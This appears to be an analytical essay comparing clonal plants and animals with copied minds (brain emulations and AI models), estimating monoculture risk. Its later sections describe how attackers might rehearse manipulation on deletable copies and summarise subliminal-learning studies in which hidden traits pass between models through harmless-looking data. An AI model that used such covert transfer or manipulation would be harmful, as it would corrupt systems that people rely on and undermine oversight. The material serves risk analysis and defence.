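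Skeleton weed is the best test of whether the absence of a matched enemy matters. After the rust arrived, Form A lost ground while Form C, which the rust can't infect, spread. Knotweed shows that an enemy can be brought to a plant and still fail to establish itself, since people have released hundreds of thousands of psyllids without producing a lasting population.

Evidence from South Africa's plantations suggests that local pathogens are slow to attack trees with no native relatives, such as the pines there. But it doesn't show how much more damage pathogens do when the trees are genetically uniform.

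Separating stands protects a clone only if enemies have trouble crossing the gaps. Suppose a clone grows in ten stands along a river and an enemy reaches the stand at one end. If the enemy has a 50% chance of crossing each of the nine gaps, it has about a 0.2% chance of reaching every stand. With a 90% chance per gap, that rises to about 39%. Knotweed in Britain grows mostly in small, scattered patches, but this protection remains untested because no enemy matched to it has spread there. The English elm also grew in many separate places, but flying beetles and imported timber carried its disease between them.

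An epidemic can subside even within a uniform population. *Converging seasonal prevalence dynamics in experimental epidemics* describes water flea populations that each began as a single susceptible clone. Infection still rose and fell with the seasons, so the decline did not require resistant genotypes to take over. The populations became somewhat more diverse after the first winter, when fleas hatched from eggs produced by self-fertilisation. In southern Finland, a single clone often starts a new water flea population, and if one population dies out, colonists from another can restart it.

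Replacement works best when the new growth has different defences. New dandelion clones can arise through crosses with sexual plants, and growers replaced the Gros Michel banana with a variety that resisted the same wilt. Pando replaces dead stems from its roots, which is enough after a storm. But elm suckers grow up as susceptible as the trees they replace.

### Keeping leaf blight away from Asian rubber

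Rubber growers in Asia have benefited from the absence of a devastating enemy for more than a century, and governments now try to keep that enemy out. The rubber tree, *Hevea brasiliensis*, is native to the Amazon, and *Morphological and Molecular Characterization of Calonectria foliicola Associated with Leaf Blight* dates its arrival in Asia to the end of the 19th century. Growers commonly multiply a productive tree by grafting its buds onto seedling roots, so the trunks and crowns of the grafted trees form a single clone.

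South American leaf blight ruined rubber plantations in tropical America in the early 20th century. *Erasing the Past* (da Hora Júnior, de Macedo and colleagues, 2014) gives as the leading example Fordlandia, in the Brazilian Amazon, which failed despite enormous investment in research and development. The fungus infects young leaves, stems and fruit. The trees lose their leaves, and repeated outbreaks can kill them. When the paper was written, Southeast Asia was still free of the disease and had become the main source of the world's natural rubber.

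The contrast between the two regions is weak evidence about cloning itself. The fungus infects at least five species of *Hevea*, so it specializes in rubber trees and their relatives rather than in one genotype. A genetically varied plantation might have suffered badly too. The case does show that a vulnerable crop can thrive on a huge scale while a major enemy is absent.

Distance helps because the fungus's asexual spores mostly spread the disease from an infected tree to others nearby. Its sexual spores can travel further, and they restart epidemics after periods when the trees have no young leaves. An ocean is hard for either kind of spore to cross, but people can carry the fungus across on living plants.

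Quarantine is meant to close that route. Seven countries, including Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, prepared the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's (FAO's) *Pest Risk Analysis for South American Leaf Blight (SALB) of Rubber (Hevea)* as a scientific basis for regional trade rules. FAO's *Protection against South American leaf blight of rubber* gives quarantine officials guidelines and a work plan for importing budwood, the shoots cut for grafting. Growers need budwood to clone a tree, so the practice that makes plantations uniform can also spread the fungus.

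Governments have not always agreed about the rules. According to FAO's *Development of a pest risk analysis for South American Leaf Blight*, rubber-growing countries asked to keep the existing clauses on leaf blight when the regional plant protection commission updated its agreement in 1999. FAO also describes a commission session where some delegates objected that the specific measures lacked scientific evidence. An analysis presented there concluded that restrictions on budwood from infected countries were justified, and that treatment and a period of growth in quarantine could manage the risk.

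The delegates' objection is hard to answer from the record alone. Asia has had both an ocean and import controls to keep the blight out, so nobody knows how often the fungus would have arrived without the controls. Asian rubber trees still get leaf spots, wilt and other diseases from several other fungi, and quarantine against leaf blight can't prevent local fungi from adapting.

Keeping an enemy out can also make its eventual arrival more damaging. Where leaf blight is absent, growers can't see which trees resist it, so they have little reason to favour those trees. According to *Performance- and Resistance-Related Early Responses of Colombian Elite Rubber Tree Genotypes*, world rubber production rose from 2.1 million tons in 1961 to 14.8 million in 2020 and supports the livelihoods of about 20 million people. This growth has increased the damage the blight could do. Resistant trees from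 South America would be useful insurance, but importing them carries some risk of importing the blight.

### The marbled crayfish

The marbled crayfish, *Procambarus virginalis*, is an animal clone that has spread quickly. It is the only known decapod (the group that includes crabs and shrimps) that always reproduces from unfertilised eggs, according to *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar*. The first record comes from the German aquarium trade in 1995. People introduced it to Madagascar around 2005, and *Rapid Epigenetic Adaptation in Animals and Its Role in Invasiveness* reports that it now occupies more than 100,000 square kilometres there.

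The evidence that the marbled crayfish is one clone is strong. *The marbled crayfish as a paradigm for saltational speciation* reports identical mitochondrial genomes in two laboratory lines and in wild populations from Germany and Madagascar. Animals usually inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers, so a sexual population with one female founder could also have identical sequences. But *Phylogeographic reconstruction of the marbled crayfish origin* reports that whole genomes also differ very little worldwide and show no sign of recombination.

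It is harder to say whether the marbled crayfish has benefited from enemy release. Its rapid spread isn't enough to show that it has. The definition requires a native range, and sources differ on whether this crayfish emerged in the German aquarium trade or came to Germany from the United States. The nearest substitute is the range of its sexually reproducing relative, the slough crayfish of Florida. Researchers could compare the parasites of the two species and test whether any that the marbled crayfish lacks would slow its growth.

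*Rapid Epigenetic Adaptation in Animals* argues that chemical changes to the DNA very likely help the crayfish adapt to different habitats, because it has almost no genetic variation for selection to act on. However, a single genotype might cope with many habitats without any inherited adaptation, as Baker suggested for weeds. And coping with warm or acidic water would not mean the crayfish could resist a new disease.

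*Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation* reports that populations in different places already show systematic genetic differences. One of these differences might eventually affect resistance, but without sex, useful mutations from two populations can't come together in the same offspring. The crayfish shows that a uniform animal population can expand rapidly, but it has existed for too short a time to be good evidence of long-term safety.

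### One clone or four?

The value of having several clones depends on whether one cares more about average losses or about losing everything. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that a matched enemy arrives and destroys a clone, and that nothing replaces it. The clone has a 99% chance of surviving each year, so

chance of loss within n years = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 39% for 50 years and 63% for 100.

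Now suppose four clones each make up a quarter of the population. Each faces the same 1% risk, but from its own enemy, and the enemies arrive independently.

| | One clone | Four clones |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the population lost in 50 years | 39% | 39% |
| Chance of losing everything in 50 years | 39% | 2% |
| Average share of the population lost in 100 years | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of losing at least one clone in 100 years | 63% | 98% |
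| Chance of losing everything in 100 years | 63% | 16% |

The average loss is the same, but someone with four clones is almost certain to lose at least one and much less likely to lose them all (0.63⁴, or 16%). A farmer who can't survive a total loss would therefore prefer to plant four clones, while a weed controller who wants the whole population gone would prefer to face one.

Growing several clones is much safer if the farmer can replace the ones that are lost. If the farmer could replace each lost clone within a year with one that resisted the enemy, all four would have to fail in the same year before the farmer lost everything. The chance of that is one in 100 million each year. With only one clone, the farmer would have nothing to sell while the replacement grew.

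The weakest assumption here is that the clones' risks are independent. Dutch elm disease killed several species of elm, so four elm clones would not have faced four separate risks. Suppose half of each clone's yearly risk comes from an enemy that can destroy all four, and the other half from an enemy that attacks only that clone. The chance of losing all four within 100 years rises from 16% to about 41%. Four varieties with the same resistance gene could therefore provide much less protection than four with independent risks.

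The example may also understate the benefit of diversity, because it assumes that a matched enemy always destroys its clone. In Lively's model, a strain might fail to spread if the four clones grew in a well-mixed stand, which would also reduce average losses.

### How little one survivor proves

Japanese knotweed has lived in Britain for roughly 170 years without collapsing. That sounds like strong evidence of safety, but it is compatible with a substantial yearly risk. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to find the highest risk that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible. They look for the yearly risk p at which there would be only a 5% chance of n years without a loss:

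(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 170 years, this gives 3/170, or about 1.8% a year.

The rule gives an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower. But knotweed's record isn't long enough to confidently rule out a yearly risk of 1.8%, which would give a clone a 60% chance of collapsing in the next 50 years. At the 1% yearly risk in the example above, about 18% of clones would survive for 170 years. The marbled crayfish has an even shorter record, and thirty years without a collapse would leave yearly risks of up to about 10% plausible.

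These calculations assume that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful when trade keeps opening new routes for enemies. If the Romans did bring the English elm to Britain, it had stood there for nearly 1,900 years by the 1920s. Treating those years as free of epidemics would have put the upper limit on the annual risk at about 0.16%. Two epidemics arrived within the next 50 years, the second on imported timber. The elm's earlier history reflected the risk when people moved much less wood between continents.

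Selection makes the evidence weaker still, because people noticed knotweed and Pando only once they were large, widespread or old. The rule of three doesn't allow for this, because it applies to a clone that someone chose at the start and then followed, whatever happened to it.

Long survival is some evidence that a clone is safe. Suppose half of all new clones have a 0.1% yearly risk of dying out and the other half have a 3% risk. After 100 years, about 90% of the safer clones remain but only 5% of the others, so roughly 95% of the survivors are of the safer kind. The survivors' average yearly risk is about 0.25%, compared with 1.55% for the original group. An old clone may therefore deserve some of its reputation, but anyone who used its record to predict a new clone's fate would greatly underestimate the danger.

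A better estimate would list clones from the time people first planted or introduced them and count every later loss. It could combine many short histories. Thirty clones that each went 100 years without a collapse would provide 3,000 clone-years, enough to put the average yearly risk below about 0.1% if their fates were independent. Thirty plantations of one clone would not count as thirty clones, because a single enemy matched to that clone could destroy them all.

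## Would copied minds be free of adapted attackers?

People may one day clone minds as well as plants. A brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces how a particular person's brain works. Nobody has made one, but if someone did, its owner could run a million copies of it, as with any other program. Companies already run AI systems this way, letting thousands of people talk to separate copies of one model at the same time. "Copied minds" here means both brain emulations and AI systems, and the "template" is the original mind or model that people copy.

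Copied minds share the weaknesses of their template, much as the ramets of a clone share their defences. Their enemies are people or programs that exploit, corrupt or manipulate them. An attacker who can defeat one copy can probably defeat them all, so the monoculture argument applies. It is less clear that copied minds could go as long as knotweed has without enemies adapted to them.

### What Shulman and Hanson expected

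Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the good of the group. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, copy it for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. The owner could also use psychological tests and staged situations to measure copies' loyalty. Every new copy would start with the same motives as the ones tested. Since experience might change a copy's values, the owner would replace it after a short period of work with a fresh copy of the same saved state.

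Shulman was mainly concerned with whether an owner could trust the copies, but he also discussed theft. He thought the incentives for piracy would be "unprecedently great", because emulations would make up a much larger share of business costs than any software does today.

The economist Robin Hanson also expected theft to be a serious problem. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines an economy run by emulations, or "ems". He calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Most ems would fear "mind-theft", since a thief could enslave or torture a stolen copy or learn its secrets. Hanson thinks they would have many ways to prevent it.

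Theft would be especially dangerous if the thief could test copies as Shulman's owner does. Unlike an ordinary fraudster, the thief could delete a copy after a failed trick and try another trick on a fresh copy that didn't remember the first attempt. A trick that worked would probably work on every other copy in the same state.

Loyalty within a clan would not prevent such theft. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post replying to Shulman, Hanson points out that ems with shared values would still need property rights to stop copies of other ems from robbing or enslaving them. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the risks of emulation depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. All of this is speculation about a technology that doesn't exist, but theft is a problem for any mind that runs as software.

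### Do the conditions for enemy release hold?

In one respect, an emulation would be an excellent example of enemy release. It would have no body for a virus or bacterium to infect, so it would escape human infectious diseases and could presumably get more work done as a result. But it would run on a computer, where it would face different enemies.

Enemy release lasts only if the most harmful enemies are specialists, those enemies have trouble following their host, and local enemies are slow to replace them. Copied minds meet the first condition only partly. A new template may at first face no attacks designed for it, because nobody outside its owner's organisation has studied it. But many attackers are generalists. Someone who steals a password can break into the computer running a mind without knowing anything about the mind. A fraudster could tell an emulation the same lies that work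 on people, since it would have a human's habits of trust. Using many templates would do little to stop either attacker, just as more genetic variety in an aspen grove might do little to stop deer.

An emulation might not even be new to its attackers. It would have the memories and temperament of a real person, so anyone who knew that person well would already have some idea of how to manipulate the copies.

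The second condition fails for any copies connected to a network. An ocean has helped keep leaf blight away from Asian rubber trees, but an attack on networked copies can cross the world in seconds. Unlike the knotweed psyllid, it doesn't have to survive a winter or avoid predators. On an open network, the number of other copies that each infected copy can reach (B in Lively's model) could be almost as large as the whole population.

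The third condition fails because human attackers can design their attacks. They can study a target, learn from failed attempts and buy working methods from one another, whereas a fungus that can't infect a clone depends on a useful mutation. The closest parallel among the plants is the rust that researchers brought to Australia to attack skeleton weed. Design doesn't guarantee success, as the attempts to control knotweed show, but it makes copied minds much less likely to stay free of adapted attackers for long by luck.

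### More copies, more reward

Attackers also have a reason to prefer common templates. Suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop and earns $20 from each copy it defeats. Against 10,000 copies, it would lose $800,000. Against 10 million, it would make a profit of $199 million. A plant disease can also spread further when its host is common, but attackers, unlike a fungus, can invest in advance because they expect a large return.

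The risk formula in the previous section used a fixed chance that a matched enemy arrives. For copied minds, that chance should rise as the template spreads. A safe record with 10,000 copies would therefore be weak evidence about the danger to 10 million, just as the English elm's long history was weak evidence about the danger once people were shipping timber between continents.

Scale also helps the defenders. If the owner of 10 million copies spends $1 per copy on security, every copy can use the results of $10 million of work. An owner of 10,000 copies would have to spend $1,000 per copy to fund the same work. A common template could therefore be safer than a rare one if the extra defence outweighs the extra attention from attackers, but nobody knows which would grow faster.

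### The argument over Windows

Computer security specialists have debated a similar question for decades. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer writes that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" for software, at a conference in 1997.

The debate became much more public in September 2003, when Dan Geer and six other specialists published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They blamed the internet's frailty on Microsoft's dominance and the complexity of its code. A trade association that included several of Microsoft's competitors published the report, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of a consulting company after co-writing the report.

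*Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) presents both sides of the argument. Geer distinguished attacks on unique, essential systems, such as an airport's radar, from what he called cascade failure, in which each computer that falls to an attack then attacks others. The owner of a unique system can pay for spares and several layers of defence. A cascade is harder to stop, and Geer argued that it spreads most easily when all machines are identical, because the attack only has to find ones it hasn't yet reached. In Lively's terms, the share of susceptible hosts, g, is then 1.

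Geer also said that Microsoft's near-monopoly of desktop computers attracted a near-monopoly of attacks, but this does not by itself show that attackers prefer common systems. If 90% of computers ran one system and attacks landed at random, that system would suffer 90% of the attacks, but each computer running it would be in no more danger than any other. Evidence of a preference would require the system's share of attacks to be larger than its share of computers. Even then, the system might have been attacked more because it had more flaws, and Geer blamed both its uniformity and the number of its flaws.

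Aucsmith replied that diversity is costly, because a business that uses several kinds of computer has to maintain them all and adapt its own programs to each. He drew a comparison with airlines, which fly only a few types of aircraft to save money even though one design defect could ground a whole fleet. He also noted that living things vary in their defences while sharing much of the same basic chemistry. In his view, computers could likewise combine varied antivirus programs and firewalls with standard interfaces.

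The airline comparison works less well for society. An airline may sensibly accept a small risk of having its fleet grounded, because passengers can fly with its competitors. But if the competitors all fly the same aircraft, a grounding leaves passengers stranded. An owner may likewise save money by using only one template, while the people who depend on it suffer much of the harm when it fails.

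Aucsmith's comparison with living things suggests that copies might vary in their defences without being different minds. In 2006 Microsoft announced a defence of this kind for Windows Vista, code-scrambling that would make it harder for worms and viruses to spread. Geer told CIO Insight that he felt "total vindication" at the company's direction. Software companies can vary such details from one machine to the next without changing what a program does, whereas growers can't give every tree in an orchard different defences and still keep it the same clone. But varying the machines protects a mind only from attacks on the machines, so a mind that tends to believe a certain lie will believe it on any computer.

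Hanson's blog post gives another reason to expect some variety. If an owner kept only one main version of an emulation and used short-lived copies for all the work, the copies could not adapt far to their jobs. Copies that did adapt would be hard to merge back into one mind, and the best all-rounder might do each job worse than a specialised copy. Owners might therefore let copies diverge. The divergence would probably protect the copies only against attacks that depend on whatever had changed.

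### Traits that pass between copies

AI systems provide more direct evidence of what copies share. Developers often make specialised versions of a general-purpose AI model, called a base model, by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples. Cloud et al. (2025) found that one model can pass a trait to another through fine-tuning data that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

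*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune another copy, the student, on these numbers, which never mention cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models and observed it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

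"Subliminal Learning" found that a student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model could pick up the teacher's traits, but it did not find this effect between models that had started training from different random settings. Its mathematical explanation was that learning from a teacher's output moves a student towards the teacher if both started from the same settings. The numbers resemble an enemy matched to one clone, because they affect copies of the teacher but not other models.

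Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, proposed how this works inside the model. In their account:

1. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction.
2. This shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes.
3. As the student learns to imitate those numbers, its own activity shifts in the same direction.
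4. In a copy of the teacher, that direction also means a liking for cats, so the student acquires one.

A different model would represent a liking for cats with a different direction in its activity, so the numbers would not have the same effect. Blank and colleagues tested this by pushing each model's activity along its own direction for a trait and checking whether the model got better at predicting text written by a teacher with that trait. The push helped most reliably when the teacher was a copy of the same model. It made OLMo, another open model, worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

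A shared base model makes it possible for traits to transfer between copies, but doesn't guarantee it. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals in Qwen. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), pushing the model directly produced no preference for the animal, and the students didn't acquire one either.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the match need not be exact. They mainly used Pythia, a family of small open models that includes versions with different starting settings or different orders of training data. They trained thousands of students on teachers' numbers and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a model given no preference. In the table, a run counts as successful if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

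| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance alone would rarely have produced a success rate above about 5% in any row, so the trait did pass between different models, though far less often than between copies. The gap was narrower within the OLMo family, where the trait passed in 86% of runs between copies and in 37% to 48% of runs for other pairs.

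The advantage of copies disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Some of this transfer was probably ordinary learning, because the probabilities included those for animal names. In a related test that left out animal names, the preference still passed weakly between copies, but hardly at all from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

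Tang and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered text, so using a different base model doesn't guarantee protection from tampered data.

Subliminal learning need not involve an attacker, and a liking for bears is harmless. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that studies like these don't show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only the concept of the animal. The experiments also concern training, so copies that never learn from one another's output would not be exposed in this way. There is no comparable evidence for brains.

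Researchers also disagree about how specific the training conditions have to be. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Blank and colleagues found that the effect also required a training algorithm that adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately. Tang and colleagues produced it without either, though only in a small model.

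The results still suggest that if an attacker corrupted one copied mind and its owner then trained other copies on that copy's work, the corruption might pass to them through text that looked harmless. The same text would probably have less effect on copies of an unrelated template.

### Keeping attackers out

If attackers can adapt quickly, the owner of a template can try to make it harder to study or reach by restricting access, somewhat like the quarantine on rubber trees. An attacker who can't get a copy has fewer chances to rehearse. But a single theft could permanently undo this protection, since the thief can make more copies and share them. Copies that do useful work also have to deal with other people, and anyone who can talk to an AI system can test its responses, at least until its owner notices and blocks them.

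Secrecy also has drawbacks. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that open emulation technology would be safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but might be more dangerous if computer insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". They tentatively favoured openness. Their argument is about the technology in general, so an owner could publish the software for running emulations and still keep each template private.

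Isolation can protect copies even from someone who has studied the template. Shulman suggested that states could enforce treaties using joint teams of emulations, which would communicate with the outside only in short, public messages. Hanson describes putting two temporary copies in a "safe" that lets out only one yes-or-no answer. This limits how much the copies can reveal, but someone could still deceive them through the information they are given. Isolation also suits few jobs, since copies that advise customers or negotiate contracts need to communicate freely with outsiders.

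An owner can also check a copy against the template, which foresters can't do with an ageing aspen stem. If a copy is not supposed to change, any difference is a warning sign. Minds that learn are harder to check because most of their changes are legitimate. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* uses the changes that fine-tuning made to a student model to identify traits the student acquired subliminally, without looking at the training data. If this also works for more important traits than favourite animals, owners could look for corruption that isn't visible in the text.

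### Repairing every copy at once

When Fusarium wilt reached Gros Michel bananas, growers had to replant with another variety. Unlike the grower of any plant clone, the owner of a copied mind could fix a weakness once and send the repair to every copy within minutes. A uniform population could then respond to an attack before it spread far, provided that the owner noticed the attack and knew how to stop it.

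But the channel that carries the repairs can also spread a mistake to every copy. CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which protects computers from attack, receives frequent updates that help it recognise new threats. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live for only 78 minutes.

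CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a feature added in February 2024, which was supposed to check 21 pieces of information although the program supplied only 20. At first this did no harm, because the tests and the first several updates accepted anything in the 21st place. The July update was the first to require a particular value there, so the program tried to read an item that didn't exist and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had approved the update because they were also written for 21 items.

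No attacker was involved. The computers failed together because they had the same flaw and received the same update. The flaw was harmless for five months, until the 21st item mattered, so no one could have predicted the failure from the computers' record during that time.

The failure also shows that a small share of a population can matter a lot. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1% of Windows devices crashed. If each of Hanson's 1,000 clans made up an equal share of the workforce, losing one would remove only 0.1% of it. But Hanson also expects copies of one highly trained em to fill all the positions in some range of jobs. If all air traffic controllers came from one clan, losing that clan would stop all air traffic.

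After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases. Each update now goes first to a small group of computers and reaches more only if nothing goes wrong. Customers also have more control over when they receive updates. These changes make a faulty update less damaging but delay useful repairs.

Suppose one repair in 1,000 is faulty and would disable every copy that received it. Sending each repair to all the copies at once would then disable an average of 0.1% of them per repair. If the owner instead sent each repair to 1% of the copies and waited a day, a faulty one would disable only that 1%, but the other 99% would remain open to attack for the day. If the chance of an attack defeating all of them in that time were more than about one in 1,000, the delay would lose more copies on average than it saved.

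But this treats a crash and a successful attack as equally bad. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the failure, whereas stolen secrets can't be recovered in the same way.

Copied minds might recover from a crash even more easily. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save archive copies at least every five minutes of their own experience. If an attack destroyed every running copy and the owner noticed immediately, the copies would lose only a few minutes of memory. But if the attacker had been corrupting them unnoticed for a month, the owner might have to go back that far to find a clean archive. The restored copies would still have the original weakness until someone repaired it.

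### Replacing the template

Shulman's plan to regularly replace working copies with fresh ones would remove corruption that had built up in individual copies, provided the saved state was clean. But each fresh copy would have the same defences as the one before, like an elm sucker growing from the roots of a dead tree. The owner would have to replace the template to make attackers start again.

How much this helps depends on how quickly attackers work. Suppose an attacker needs 60 days on average to find a way to defeat a template, and is equally likely to succeed on any day of trying. If the owner replaces the template every T days and n attackers work independently, then

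chance of success before replacement = 1 − e^(−nT/60)

where e is about 2.718. If T is 30, one attacker has a 39% chance of success. Ten attackers have a 99% chance that at least one of them succeeds.

The next table shows the effect of faster replacement. The last column assumes that a successful attack immediately defeats every copy and keeps working until the owner replaces the template.

| Template replaced every | Chance of success, one attacker | Chance of success, ten attackers | Share of time compromised, ten attackers |
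|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 99% | 80% |
| 7 days | 11% | 69% | 41% |
| 1 day | 2% | 15% | 8% |

With ten attackers, the owner would have to replace the template about every seven hours to keep the chance of a successful attack on each template below 5%.

Replacing the template does not delay the attackers' first success in this example, because an attacker who has failed for 29 days is no closer to succeeding than one who starts today. It does make a successful attack stop working sooner. This also makes attacks less profitable, which might reduce the number of attackers.

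Replacing the template would help more if attackers had to make gradual progress. Suppose an attack has two stages, each taking 30 days on average, and the attacker has to start over with every new template. The two stages still take 60 days on average, but the chance of finishing both within 30 days falls from 39% to 26%. If no attack could be ready in less than 40 days, replacing the template every 30 days would stop every attack.

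Replacing templates would help less if attackers could apply what they had learned from old ones. If that experience cut the average time to a successful attack from 60 days to 30, one attacker's chance of success against a template used for 30 days would rise to 63%. Attackers who shared their discoveries might improve faster still.

The ten attackers may also be less independent than the formula assumes. If half of all templates had no weakness that any attacker could find, adding more attackers could not raise their combined chance of success above 50%.

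It would also be hard to produce a genuinely new template every month. Hanson expects ems to grow mentally inflexible and retire after a few centuries of experience. His typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it would live through 200 years in about 73 days. But its replacement could be a younger copy of the same person, with many of the same weaknesses. And if the attackers were also ems running at that speed, they would do 60 days of work in less than an hour and a half.

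For AI systems, a new template means a new model. Developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones because this is a cheap way to pass on useful skills. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that unintended traits can be passed on too, most strongly when both models have the same base. A replacement made this way might inherit the old model's weaknesses, so attackers could reuse much of their earlier work.
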